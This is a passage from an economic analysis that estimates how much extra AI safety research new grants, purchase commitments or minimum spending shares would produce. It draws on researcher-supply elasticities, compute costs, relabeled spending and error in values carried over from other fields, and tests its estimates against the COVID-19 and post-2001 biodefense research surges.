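| 0.5 | 0.33% | 0.42% | 0.56% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.59% | 0.71% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.74% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 0.80% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The last column is realistic for some programs. In summer 2027, a MATS fellow's stipend will make up 44 percent of the combined budget for stipend and computing (not counting housing, meals and staff). If researchers can also use more computing power in place of scarce colleagues, the loss is smaller than the table shows.

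Assuming a constant price is reasonable for outside funders who pay for experiments on small or openly available models, since they buy a tiny part of the world's computing power. The assumption fails for experiments on the most advanced models. Only the companies that own those models can run many of these experiments, so a university with a large grant may still be unable to run them. Inside a company, safety teams compete for computing power with paying customers and capability research.

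A funder can also provide computing power directly. The UK AISI offers Alignment Project grantees cloud computing and access to models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. Romer similarly suggested that a government that wanted scientists to have more laboratory equipment could save money by subsidizing only the equipment. Credits cannot go directly into salaries, so they don't help someone who has a good idea but no salary. However, a grantee who had planned to buy computing power can spend the saved money on something else.

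### Which tasks AI has made cheap

AI agents could ease the shortage of researchers much more than a training program could. In Chen and colleagues' alignment experiment, agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while people cost $150 an hour. Anthropic's work with Theorem suggests the same for defensive tools. Claude produced proofs for 123 libraries in a single project, whereas experts had earlier needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4.

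In both cases a computer could check the result, using test scores for the alignment methods and a proof checker for the software. The properties to prove about the software were also fairly easy to agree on. For example, some of the proofs show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, which nearly everyone wants from nearly every program. Nobody has a comparable mathematical statement of what it means for an AI agent to do what its user intends.

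Judging research ideas is much harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the best model may have done little better than chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The newer models are far better at mathematics and programming but have not clearly improved at this task, though the experts' choices could also be wrong.

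*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes the same problem in a model of AI research in general. If agents lack good research judgment, a shortage of people can limit progress no matter how many agents a company runs. Computing power for experiments can also limit progress if better ideas are of little use without more experiments to test them.

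| Task | Cost with current AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trying many training methods against a known failure | Low | Tests give each method a score |
| Proving a stated property of a program | Low and falling | A proof checker confirms the result |
| Deciding which failures or properties matter | High | People still have to choose them |
| Building a test that a model cannot pass by cheating | High | A high score may not mean the problem is solved |
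| Choosing between research proposals | High | Models agree with experts much less often than people do |
| Running experiments on the largest models | High | They need a lot of computing power and the developer's permission |

Cheap AI agents can greatly increase how much research a budget buys, but they may barely change how much of the next dollar goes to higher pay. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work at $150 an hour, or $15,000. If agents take over 80 of those hours at $4 each and people do the other 20, the project costs $3,320. This assumes that an agent does as much in an hour as a person, and it leaves out the cost of computing power for experiments.

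The same money pays for about 4.5 times as many projects, but people still account for $3,000 of each project's $3,320 cost, or 90 percent. These people are scarce, and they now spend their time choosing problems and checking results. With a supply elasticity of 1, a 1 percent larger budget now adds 0.53 percent more research, compared with 0.50 percent before.

This would change if agents learned to do the remaining 20 hours too, because almost all new money would then go to computing power and researchers' pay would hardly matter. It would also change if agents let less experienced people do useful work, because many more people would then qualify. Even Resolution, which automates part of its research, seems to expect both people and computing power to remain scarce, since part of its grant depends on its hiring and computing needs.

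For defensive tools, AI agents may already do a larger share of the work. People can choose one property, such as the absence of memory errors, and check for it in thousands of programs. Progress is then limited by how many repairs the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, can review. A funding program that paid only for finding flaws could leave them with more reports than they could handle.

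### Existing work under a new name

Some funding adds no research because companies relabel other costs as research. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) measured this in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. The Chinese government cut a company's income tax rate from 25 to 15 percent if its research spending reached a certain share of sales, between 3 and 6 percent depending on the company's size. Many companies reported spending just above the threshold. Their other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the same point, which suggests that they had moved ordinary costs into the research account. The economists estimated that about 24 percent of reported research spending was relabeled.

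Tax authorities elsewhere have also had trouble deciding what counts as research. In the 1990s, US authorities rejected 20 to 30 percent of the spending that companies claimed for the research tax credit each year, according to Romer. Some of those companies may have honestly disagreed with the authorities about the definition, and the authorities probably accepted some spending that had been relabeled as research.

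Nobody appears to have estimated a similar percentage for AI safety, but relabeling other work as safety research would be easy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. On many tests, more capable models scored higher, so a company could present ordinary capability progress as progress on safety. Training on human feedback raises the same difficulty because it benefits both safety and customers.

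The risk depends on the policy. A grant reviewer can read a proposal, ask what the applicant would do without the money, and check the results later. A tax credit or a minimum share for safety covers thousands of smaller spending decisions, and companies have a strong reason to label them favorably. China's program resembles a minimum share in that companies gained a lot by crossing a fixed threshold. Regulators could look for the same warning sign, a sudden drop in another category of spending at companies that had just reached the minimum.

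Relabeling can still influence later research. A researcher who describes an interpretability project as alignment work to get a grant may start attending alignment conferences and choose a more relevant project next time. But a funder should not count the first project as additional research if it would have happened anyway.

### A range for the share that is new

Combining these losses requires assumptions about supply, the cost of computing power and relabeling. The calculation below assumes that 70 percent of each budget goes to people. For alignment, it uses supply elasticities from 0.5 to 2. The low value is close to what GATE's hiring assumption implies, and the high value is at the lower end of the range that Goolsbee's overall estimate implies. For defensive tools, it uses elasticities from 1 to 4, because this work can draw on the much larger pool of software engineers and because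 agents can do more of it.

| | Share left after higher pay | Share of that which is not relabeled | Share that becomes additional research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 42% to 74% | 75% to 95% | 31% to 70% |
| Defensive tools | 59% to 85% | 70% to 95% | 41% to 81% |

The most pessimistic assumption about relabeling in alignment is close to the Chinese estimate. The assumption for defensive tools is slightly more pessimistic because companies can describe many ordinary products as security tools. Careful review of each project could keep the loss near 5 percent in either field.

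These shares apply to total new research spending, after allowing for any private money that a grant brings in or displaces. If a company accepts a grant for alignment work it had planned to pay for and cuts its own budget, the estimate of displaced spending already includes that cut. Counting it again as relabeling would understate how much research the grant adds.

The ranges measure the amount of research, not its quality. The benefit could be greater than the table suggests if targeted grants attract unusually productive people, as Myers found at the NIH, or smaller if a program expands so fast that it has to accept much weaker applicants.

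The table's estimates also apply only to fairly small increases in spending. Under the same assumptions for alignment, tripling a budget (a 200 percent increase) would increase research by about 54 to 123 percent before any relabeling. Between 27 and 61 percent of the new money would then become research, compared with 42 to 74 percent for the smaller increases in the table. A company that had to triple its safety spending could turn more of the money into research by moving its own capability researchers to safety at their current pay, if they were willing and able to do the work.

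## How wrong can an estimate carried over from another field be?

An elasticity from medicine, energy or defense could easily be too high or too low for AI by a factor of four. This is a judgment, because nobody can check such an estimate until someone measures the response in AI directly. But similar errors have been measured many times by environmental economists, who use values from one place in another, and by development economists, who study how well one program's results predict those of the next.

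### Borrowed values in environmental economics

Governments sometimes need to know what people would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. A new survey takes time and money, so economists often borrow a value from a study of a different river. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains how they test this shortcut. They do an original study at the new river as well, then compare its result with the borrowed value. The transfer error, as a percentage, is

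|borrowed value ÷ value measured at the new site − 1| × 100

If the borrowed value is $60 per household and the new study finds $40, the error is 50 percent.

Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from Benefit Transfer Errors?*, collected 1,071 of these errors from 31 studies.

| Transfer error | All 1,071 errors | Without 146 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 39% | 33% |
| Mean | 172% | 42% |
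| Largest | 7,496% | 172% |

Half of the borrowed values were within 39 percent of the new study's result, which is good enough for many decisions. But some were useless, and the worst was about 76 times too high. Removing the outliers makes the errors look much smaller, but someone who carries over a single elasticity can't tell whether it is an outlier. By comparison, appraisals of commercial buildings are off by an average of 11 percent, according to a study that Kaul and colleagues cite.

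Kaul and colleagues found that borrowing from a similar area reduced the error, as did using a formula to adjust for differences between the sites, especially one that drew on several studies. But adjustment does not always help. For *Benefit transfer in Europe*, Ready, Navrud and colleagues ran simultaneous surveys in five European countries, asking people what they would pay to avoid illnesses related to air and water quality. Using one country's answers for another gave an average error of 38 percent, and adjusting for income, health and other measured differences did not reduce it. *How Reliable are Meta-Analyses for International Benefit Transfers?* found that errors could be large even when the studies used similar methods in countries with similar cultures and institutions. Adjusting an energy elasticity for the known differences between energy and AI may therefore improve accuracy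 less than expected.

A good estimate can also give a bad answer when multiplied by the wrong total. The OECD describes a British decision about the river Kennet that a judicial review overturned in a dispute over how many households valued the river. The competing counts differed by a factor of 75. The attempt to convert a defense elasticity into private dollars per AI safety grant failed for a similar reason.

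### How well one development program predicts the next

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) examined whether an international development program that worked in one place would work in another. It used 15,024 estimates from 635 papers, covering 20 types of program, according to Collins in *Generalisability*. It found that the effects of the same type of program varied a great deal, although differences in how the studies were set up explained an appreciable part of the variation.

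A forum post with the same title as the paper, *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quotes figures from an earlier draft. For a typical type of program and outcome, 37 percent of studies found a statistically significant benefit, 58 percent found no significant effect, and 5 percent found significant harm. One success was a poor guide to the next result. After one study found a significant benefit, the next had only about a 32 percent chance of finding one too, and a 61 percent chance of finding no significant effect. But these figures make programs look less reliable than they are, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

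Vivalt also found that programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or nonprofits, after controlling for study size. The defense and medical estimates for research grants already come from government programs, so they don't need to be adjusted down for this. But results from a small AI safety fellowship run by specialists might not hold if a government agency copied it at ten times the size.

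### Why the error is probably larger for AI

The studies Kaul and colleagues reviewed mostly carried a value for one environmental benefit to the same kind of benefit somewhere else, and Vivalt compared programs of the same type. But an estimate for AI safety often relies on data from a different field and decade that also measure a different outcome. For example, it might use patents on solar panels to predict how many people will study deception in language models.

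Economists can test an estimate carried over from one site to another only where someone has studied both sites, so these tests probably overrepresent well-studied subjects. Alignment has no second study to compare with a carried-over estimate.

The 39 percent median error probably somewhat overstates the true error of those transfers, because the value at the new site is itself an estimate and survey noise at both sites adds to the measured error. But this seems unlikely to offset the added error from applying estimates from energy or medicine to AI, since those fields differ from AI much more than the two sites differed from each other.

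### Four sources of error

*Measurement, generalization, and publication* (Rosenberger and Stanley, 2006) divides transfer error into the three sources in its title. For research policy, splitting generalization error in two is useful because more studies can reduce only one part.

| Source of error | Meaning | Effect of more studies in the original field |
|---|---|---|
| Noise within a study | A limited sample gives an imprecise estimate | Reduces it |
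| Spread between studies | Good studies of the same field get different answers because of their methods, places or periods | Reduces its effect on the average |
| Publication bias | Journals prefer clear positive results | Little effect, if journals choose the new studies in the same way |
| Difference of setting | AI responds differently from the original field | No effect |

Publication bias can be large when studies are imprecise. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.3 and every study has a standard error of 0.2. An estimate is then significantly positive only if it is above about 0.39, which happens roughly a third of the time. If journals publish only those estimates, the average published elasticity is 0.52, or 74 percent too high. With a standard error of 0.05, nearly every estimate would be significant and the bias would almost disappear.

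The two estimates of how defense and medical grants affect companies are imprecise, with confidence intervals that come close to zero. Publication bias and honest research with limited data both produce many results like this, so one can't tell from a single result whether it is biased.

### Combining the errors into one interval

A simple method is to lower the estimate to allow for publication bias, then combine the other three errors. It works in natural logarithms, so that an estimate twice too high counts as the same size of error as one twice too low. If each source has a standard deviation in those units, and the errors are unrelated, then

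total = √(noise² + spread² + setting²)

A 90 percent interval runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.645 × total) to the estimate multiplied by the same number.

For example, an analyst might start with an elasticity of 0.5 from a single study, with noise of 0.3, a spread of 0.5 and a difference in setting of 0.6. Assuming that publication bias made the estimate too high, the analyst lowers it by a fifth, to 0.4.

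| Errors included | Central estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.82 |
| Noise and spread | 0.5 | 0.19 to 1.30 |
| The same, after correcting for publication bias | 0.4 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| All four | 0.4 | 0.10 to 1.58 |
| All four, with a difference of setting of 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.06 to 2.69 |

With all four errors included, the interval runs from about a quarter of the central estimate to four times it. The study's own confidence interval alone would make the estimate look much more certain.

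The noise and the correction for publication bias are invented, but the other two inputs have some support. A spread of 0.5 is close to what the accepted range for drug markets implies if that range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. The 0.6 for setting comes from Kaul and colleagues' median error of 39 percent, assuming that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve. That assumption understates how common extreme errors are, since it puts only about 5 percent of errors above 172 percent, while about 14 percent of the actual errors were that large. The last row of the table allows for a larger difference between fields.

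Averaging ten independent studies from the original field, with the same noise and spread, would only narrow the interval from 0.10–1.58 to 0.14–1.12. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about whether AI resembles that field, which only a study of AI can resolve.

This method works for quantities whose sign is known, such as the response of new products to a larger market. It should not be used for the private money that a grant brings in or displaces, because that effect can be positive or negative, and multiplying or dividing an estimate by a positive factor can't change its sign. The analyst should instead add and subtract errors in cents per dollar.

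### From small changes to a doubling or a tenfold rise

Most elasticities come from changes of a few percent or a few tens of percent, but AI safety funding may double or triple in a year. Even the arithmetic is ambiguous for changes that large, because one can either multiply the percentage rise by the elasticity or compound it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the two methods differ widely for a large change, though they nearly agree for a small one.

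| Rise in money | Rise in research, multiplying | Rise in research, compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5% | 4.9% |
| Doubling | 50% | 41% |
| Tenfold | 450% | 216% |

Compounding is usually safer, but it assumes that the elasticity stays the same. The elasticity could fall as a field runs out of good researchers and easy ideas. It could also rise if a large program attracts people who would have ignored a small one, or pays for equipment that many projects can share. The OECD warns of the same problem with environmental values, since what people would pay for a slight improvement in water quality may be a poor guide to what they would pay for a large one.

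Two real surges offer a rough test. In one, small-change elasticities predicted far too little research. In the other, they were about right.

### The surge in COVID-19 research

Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, compared the number of clinical trials for 75 diseases with the number of deaths each disease caused, giving more weight to deaths in richer countries. A disease with a 1 percent larger market by this measure had about 0.43 percent more new trials a year. They used this relationship to predict how many trials COVID-19 should have attracted in 2020. Their central case assumed that the disease would eventually infect 70 percent of the world's population and kill 0.5 percent of those infected. The prediction in that case was 150 trials, but researchers started 1,433.

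The actual number was therefore almost ten times the prediction. With other plausible death rates and elasticities, it was between 4 and 26 times.

Most of this research added to work on other diseases instead of replacing it. Agarwal and Gaule report in a later summary that the total number of trials rose by 38 percent from 2019 to 2020, while trials for diseases other than COVID-19 fell by less than 2 percent. Their central case implies that COVID-19 enlarged the world market for medical research by 32 percent. With an elasticity of 0.43, that should have increased trials by only about 13 percent.

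Researchers also changed topics quickly. Only about 12 percent of the COVID-19 trials came from organizations that had recently run a trial on respiratory infections. Anyone relying on Myers's finding that NIH scientists needed large sums to change topic slightly would have expected a much slower response.

A larger market was only one reason for the surge. Universities, hospitals and other public organizations ran about 70 percent of the trials, and many of their researchers probably wanted to help end an emergency. The US government paid for vaccine development early on, but its advance contracts offered less than the market price for the doses. The prediction also leaves out the enormous cost of lockdowns, which gave people another reason to want a treatment. Because the disease was new, researchers had not yet tried the obvious ideas, and companies had no established drugs to compete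 with.

The number of trials is weak evidence of their quality. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* reports that by June 2023, registries listed 15,834 studies of COVID-19, compared with 509 of H1N1 flu and 140 of Ebola. Agarwal and Gaule did not assess how useful the extra trials were, and a rush of that size could easily include many that were too small or repeated each other.

### US biodefense research after 2001

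The anthrax letters of 2001 led to one of the fastest rises on record in research funding for a single topic. Most of the new money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. The figures come from *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID's reply to more than 750 microbiologists who complained that biodefense was taking money from other research.

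| NIAID | 2001 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense budget | $42 million | $1,600 million | 38 times |
| Money for biodefense research grants | $27 million | $477 million | 18 times |
| Number of biodefense research grants | 95 | 741 | 8 times |
| Number of other research grants | 3,242 | 3,376 | 4% more |

The number of biodefense grants grew proportionally less than the biodefense budget, because the share of the budget going to research grants fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 30 percent in 2004 and the average grant more than doubled in size. Some of the growth was also relabeling. NIAID acknowledged that biodefense money took over some of the anthrax and plague research that its general microbiology budget had previously paid for. The number of other grants hardly changed, so these totals show little sign of the displacement that the microbiologists feared.

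The effect on published research was smaller still. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) found that papers and authors increased after 2002, but that each anthrax or Ebola paper cost two to five times as much. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of US funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to 6. It also fell for a bacterium that the new security laws did not cover, but only from 26 to 17.

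These figures can be used to roughly check a small-change elasticity. If money for anthrax research grew 18-fold, like NIAID's biodefense grants, and papers per dollar fell from 17 to 3, the number of papers roughly tripled. With an elasticity of 0.44, the estimate for NIH grants and company patents, it would have grown about 3.5-fold.

A direct count of anthrax papers suggests faster growth. *Structure of the Anthrax Research Literature* (Kostoff, Morse and Oncu, 2008) lists the journals that published the most. Those journals published about 21 anthrax papers a year from 1991 to 2000 and about 136 a year from 2001 to mid-2007, 6.5 times as many. This probably overstates the growth of the whole field, because the list favors journals that published a lot during the surge. The count also includes papers from other countries.

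| Surge | Prediction from a small-change elasticity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 trials, 2020 | 150 | 1,433 |
| Trials for all diseases, 2020 | 13% more | 38% more |
| Anthrax papers after 2001 | 3.5 times as many | About 3 to 6.5 times as many |

The anthrax result may partly be a coincidence, because the elasticity measures patents and the laws made research more expensive just as the money arrived. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, researchers told Grant that laboratories had to pay for guards, cameras and walls, and that paperwork took up a lot of their time. At one Army laboratory, the time needed to get permission to work in a secure area rose from about one month to between six and nine. Without the new rules, the same money would probably have produced more papers. But other problems may also have added to the cost, since CSBA's *Avoiding the Plague* found signs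 of considerable waste during the rapid expansion.

*Bibliometric analysis of pathogenic organisms* (Tian, 2020) found that the yearly number of papers on anthrax, plague and Ebola rose rapidly and then gradually declined. As with energy patents, the policy raised the level of research for a time but did not permanently raise its growth rate.

### How AI differs from the fields economists have studied

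Four differences between AI and other fields could make elasticities from those fields systematically too high or too low for AI. Nobody appears to have measured the effects of these differences in AI, so the likely direction of each effect is a judgment.

Most of the energy estimates count patents, which companies file to protect something they hope to sell. Alignment researchers mostly publish papers and code. Patent counts can also rise without new research, as may have happened with solar power in the 1970s. An elasticity estimated from patents is therefore probably too high for alignment research but may be about right for defensive tools.

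Drug companies and energy inventors take years to respond fully, while an AI researcher can often finish an experiment in days. Popp's energy elasticity was about 0.15 after three years. If AI researchers made half of the remaining adjustment each year, instead of the energy inventors' 17 percent, the three-year elasticity would be 0.31, assuming the same long-run effect. Three-year estimates from older fields are therefore probably too low for AI, except for slow work such as designing secure chips.

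AI researchers can copy a new method from a paper or from open-source code within weeks. This makes a grant more valuable, because many other groups can build on the result. It also makes a prize or a promise to buy less attractive to a company, because competitors can use its method to win part of the reward. Estimates from other fields are therefore probably too low for grants and too high for prizes and promises to buy.

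Companies will readily do more research that improves both safety and capability, such as training on human feedback. The safety research they report could therefore grow faster than an elasticity from the energy field suggests, but that elasticity probably overstates how much research would shift from capability to safety.

### Will AI respond more or less strongly?

Researchers might respond more strongly than estimates from other fields suggest, because AI safety today has a lot in common with COVID-19 research in 2020. The field is young, so many simple ideas remain untested. AI researchers can probably change topics fairly easily, and those who worry about AI might switch for reasons other than money. AI agents can also do some of the work as soon as someone pays for the computing power, which was not possible in any of the fields economists have studied.

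Alignment research may respond less to new money than COVID-19 research did. Outside funding was on course to more than triple in 2026, so the people who were easiest to hire may already have jobs. Mentors are also scarce, and companies will compete for the same staff because capability research still earns companies far more. COVID-19 researchers could also test existing drugs in existing hospitals and see whether patients recovered, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as success.

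The anthrax case also suggests caution because safety studies could become much more expensive if companies or governments tighten security around the most capable models. Researchers may face background checks, guarded computers and limits on working with colleagues abroad. Those measures could still be worth having. Research on small, openly available models would avoid most of the added cost.

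Both cases justify a wide interval, but neither is strong enough to move the central estimate for the whole field. The response is most likely to be strong for defensive tools that computers can check, because work on them can start immediately with existing methods and AI agents. It is most likely to be weak for alignment research that needs access to the most advanced models.

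## What range results when the pieces are put together?

With plausible inputs, $1 billion a year in new alignment grants would raise alignment research by about 13 percent within three years, with an 80 percent range of 4 to 39 percent. A promise to buy $100 million of hospital security tools a year would raise research on those tools by about 7 percent. A rule requiring AI companies to spend 15 percent of their research budgets on safety would raise their safety research by about 65 percent. All three figures are illustrative because many of the inputs are judgments.

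### A formula for larger budgets

Let *B* be what a field now spends in a year and Δ*B* the money a policy adds, including any private money it brings in and minus any it displaces. Let *a* be the share of the added money that pays for new work instead of relabeled work, and *e* the supply elasticity of researchers. The amount of work researchers do is then multiplied by

(1 + *a* × Δ*B*/*B*)^(*e*/(1 + *e*))

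The bracketed term is the growth in money for real work. The exponent already accounts for the money lost to higher pay, so the share *a* must not include that loss too.

Suppose a field's budget doubles, so Δ*B*/*B* is 1. With *a* = 0.6 and *e* = 1, research grows by a factor of 1.6^0.5, or about 1.26, which is a 26 percent increase. With *a* = 0.9 and *e* = 4, it grows by a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, which is a 67 percent increase and more than twice the first.

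Technical AI safety staff have grown by about 21 percent a year, which compounds to 77 percent over three years. Even in the favorable case, the doubling adds less than that. Together, the doubling and the baseline growth would increase research by 124 percent in the first case and 196 percent in the second. Growing budgets caused some of the baseline growth, so these combined figures are correct only if the doubling comes on top of the funding growth that would have happened anyway.

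### What the field spends now

The effect of a grant program depends on the size of the field, and nobody has published a reliable total. The November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* implies that outside funders will give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of that is for later years, for governance or for other catastrophic risks, so the calculation uses an assumed $1 billion for safety research that year.

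Companies probably spend more on safety. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. In one week in July, it used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power for safety. If the same share applied to its whole research budget, Anthropic would spend about $1.2 billion a year on safety. The calculation assumes that all companies together spend $2 billion a year, which brings the field's total to $3 billion.

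The $3 billion estimate is far above older ones. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put the combined safety spending of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied guesses about team sizes by twice the typical salary, and described the result as probably too low because companies use so much computing power. Some of the difference comes from real growth and some from the method, so $3 billion could easily be wrong, and the calculation uses a range of $2 billion to $5 billion.

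### A $1 billion grant program

A new program gives $1 billion a year for alignment research. In the central case, it neither brings in nor displaces private money, 85 percent of it pays for new work, and the supply elasticity is 1. The budget grows by a third, and research is multiplied by

(1 + 0.85 × 0.333)^0.5 ≈ 1.13

The range comes from changing one input at a time. The limits for private money draw on the defense study by Moretti and colleagues, and the limits for supply draw partly on Goolsbee's work on scientists' pay. The most pessimistic value for new work is close to what economists found in a study of Chinese companies that relabeled spending as research to get a tax cut.

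| Input | Values: low, central, high | Added research at low and high values |
|---|---|---|
| Present spending in the field | $5 billion, $3 billion, $2 billion | 8% to 19% |
| Private money per grant dollar | −$0.30, $0, +$0.50 | 9% to 19% |
| Supply elasticity | 0.5, 1, 2 | 9% to 18% |
| Share that is new work | 75%, 85%, 95% | 12% to 15% |
| Transfer error | Effect divided by 2.2, unchanged, multiplied by 2.2 | 6% to 31% |

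The last row accounts for the fact that AI may respond differently from the fields economists have studied. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, Kaul and colleagues' median transfer error of 39 percent implies an 80 percent range from the estimate divided by 2.2 to the estimate multiplied by 2.2. For the central effect of 12.5 log points, transfer error alone gives a range of 5.8 to 26.9 log points.

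The calculation assumes that each input's low and high values are the ends of an 80 percent range and that the errors in different inputs are unrelated. It squares the amount each error moves the logarithm of the effect, adds the squares and takes the square root, doing this separately for upward and downward errors. The resulting range is 6 to 25 percent without transfer error and 4 to 39 percent with it.

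Transfer error accounts for more than half of the range's squared width in both directions. The size of the field, the supply of researchers and the response of private money matter less, and relabeling hardly matters. Better accounting by companies and funders would narrow the range somewhat, but a study of how AI researchers respond to grants would narrow it much more. The range may be a little too wide, since the limits for supply and private money already include guesses about how AI differs from other fields. But a surprise as large as the one in COVID-19 research, where researchers started almost ten times as many trials as an elasticity predicted, would fall far outside it.

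The 13 percent estimate also depends on the rest of the field's budget staying at $3 billion. If that budget doubled to $6 billion over the three years and the program stayed at $1 billion, the program would add only about 7 percent by the end.

### A promise to buy security tools

The second case is the earlier example of hospital security tools. Sales are $500 million a year, research spending is $100 million, and the government promises to buy another $100 million of the tools a year. The calculation assumes that hospitals would have bought a quarter of that additional amount anyway, so the market grows by $75 million, or 15 percent.

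Filson and colleagues considered 0.25 to 1.5 a reasonable long-run elasticity for US drug markets. A value of 0.6, near the middle of that range in proportional terms, multiplies research by 1.15^0.6, an increase of about 8.7 percent. If 80 percent of the increase is new work and the rest is existing products with small changes, research grows by 7 percent, or $7 million a year. That is 7 cents for each dollar of purchases.

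This calculation leaves out the exponent for higher pay because the drug studies mostly counted new products, so their elasticities already reflect any money that went to higher pay in the drug industry. Adjusting for pay again, with a supply elasticity of 2, would lower the result from 7 to 4.6 percent.

Varying the drug elasticity alone gives results from 3 to 19 percent, a wider range than transfer error gives (3 to 16 percent). The share of purchases that are new matters less. Research would grow by 5 percent if half of purchases were new and by 9 percent if all were. All the errors together give a range of 2 to 27 percent.

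A prize of the size now on offer would have a much smaller effect on a field as large as alignment. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a Survival and Flourishing Fund prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting supervised inspections between leading AI companies. That prize rewards an inspection rather than a research result. If a sponsor instead offered $20 million for an alignment method and was sure to pay, and each dollar brought 20 cents to $1 of additional research, the prize would add at most 0.7 percent to a $3 billion field.

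### A minimum share for safety

The third case is a rule that raises safety's share of AI companies' research budgets from 5 to 15 percent. If total budgets do not change, safety spending triples.

Relabeling is a bigger problem here than with grants. If a company's reported safety spending rose from $100 million to $300 million, and 24 percent of the new total was relabeled, as in the Chinese study, then $72 million of the increase would be relabeled spending and $128 million, or 64 percent, would be new. The calculation assumes that 65 percent of the increase is new, with a range of 50 to 85 percent.

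Companies can, however, move their own capability researchers to safety, so the supply elasticity may be higher than for outside grants. With a central value of 1.5, safety research is multiplied by

(1 + 0.65 × 2)^0.6 ≈ 1.65

| Input | Values: low, central, high | Added safety research at low and high values |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share before the rule | 10%, 5%, 3.4% | 18% to 102% |
| Supply elasticity | 0.5, 1.5, 4 | 32% to 95% |
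| Share that is new work | 50%, 65%, 85% | 52% to 81% |
| Rise in safety spending, as companies change their total budgets | 150%, 200%, 235% | 50% to 74% |
| Transfer error | Effect divided by 2.2, unchanged, multiplied by 2.2 | 26% to 194% |

The 3.4 percent in the first row is Olson's estimate of safety's share of staff at four AI companies, and the 10 percent is a guess. If companies already spend that much on safety, the rule would do little, which is the main reason the true effect could be far below 65 percent. A regulator could remove most of this uncertainty by requiring companies to report their spending before setting the minimum.

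The combined range for growth in research is 12 to 247 percent. The upper end is hard to believe because total safety spending rises by only 200 percent in the central case. Research could grow by 247 percent only if companies had started well below 5 percent or found much cheaper ways to work. Transfer error also matters less for this rule than for the other two policies, because the rule sets spending directly and nobody has to predict it from another field.

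The next table compares the three cases. Each effect builds up over three years, and the last two rows divide it evenly across those years.

| | Alignment grants | Hospital tool purchases | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spending per year | $1 billion | $100 million | About $4 billion, by companies |
| Research affected | All alignment research | Research on these tools | Safety research at AI companies |
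| Added research, central | 13% | 7% | 65% |
| 80% range without transfer error | 6% to 25% | 3% to 20% | 15% to 126% |
| 80% range with transfer error | 4% to 39% | 2% to 27% | 12% to 247% |
| Added growth per year, central | 4.2 log points | 2.3 log points | 16.7 log points |
| The same, 80% range with transfer error | 1.5 to 10.9 | 0.7 to 7.8 | 3.8 to 41.5 |

The rule has the largest effect mainly because it moves the most money. If companies do two-thirds of all safety research, a 65 percent rise at companies increases the field's total by 43 percent and costs about $4 billion a year. That is about 11 percent per billion dollars, slightly less than the grants achieve. It could be even less if companies hired some of the extra people away from universities and nonprofits.

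### Compared with capability research

If the policies don't affect capability research, each one raises the ratio of safety research to capability research by the same percentage as it raises safety research. Whether the ratio rises or falls over time depends on how fast capability research is growing, and measures of that growth differ enormously.

| Measure | Growth per year | Multiple after three years |
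|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety staff | 21% | 1.8 |
| Capability researchers | 30% to 40% | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 16 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times | 27 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times | 64 |

The figure for capability researchers is a rough estimate by a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The figure for chips comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You), and the figures for the two companies come from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that spending serves customers, so it is an imperfect measure of research. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of OpenAI's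 $6.8 billion in computing costs in 2024 went to research and development.

The number of alignment researchers is best compared with the number of capability researchers. If the number of capability researchers grows by 35 percent a year and the number of alignment researchers by 21 percent, the ratio of alignment to capability researchers falls to 72 percent of its present level in three years. Under the grant program, it would fall only to 82 percent (range 75 to 100 percent). Keeping the ratio constant would take 39 percent more alignment research than the baseline, which by the same formula would cost about $3.3 billion a year in new grants. The minimum share would roughly achieve this, bringing the ratio to 103 percent of its present level in the central case.

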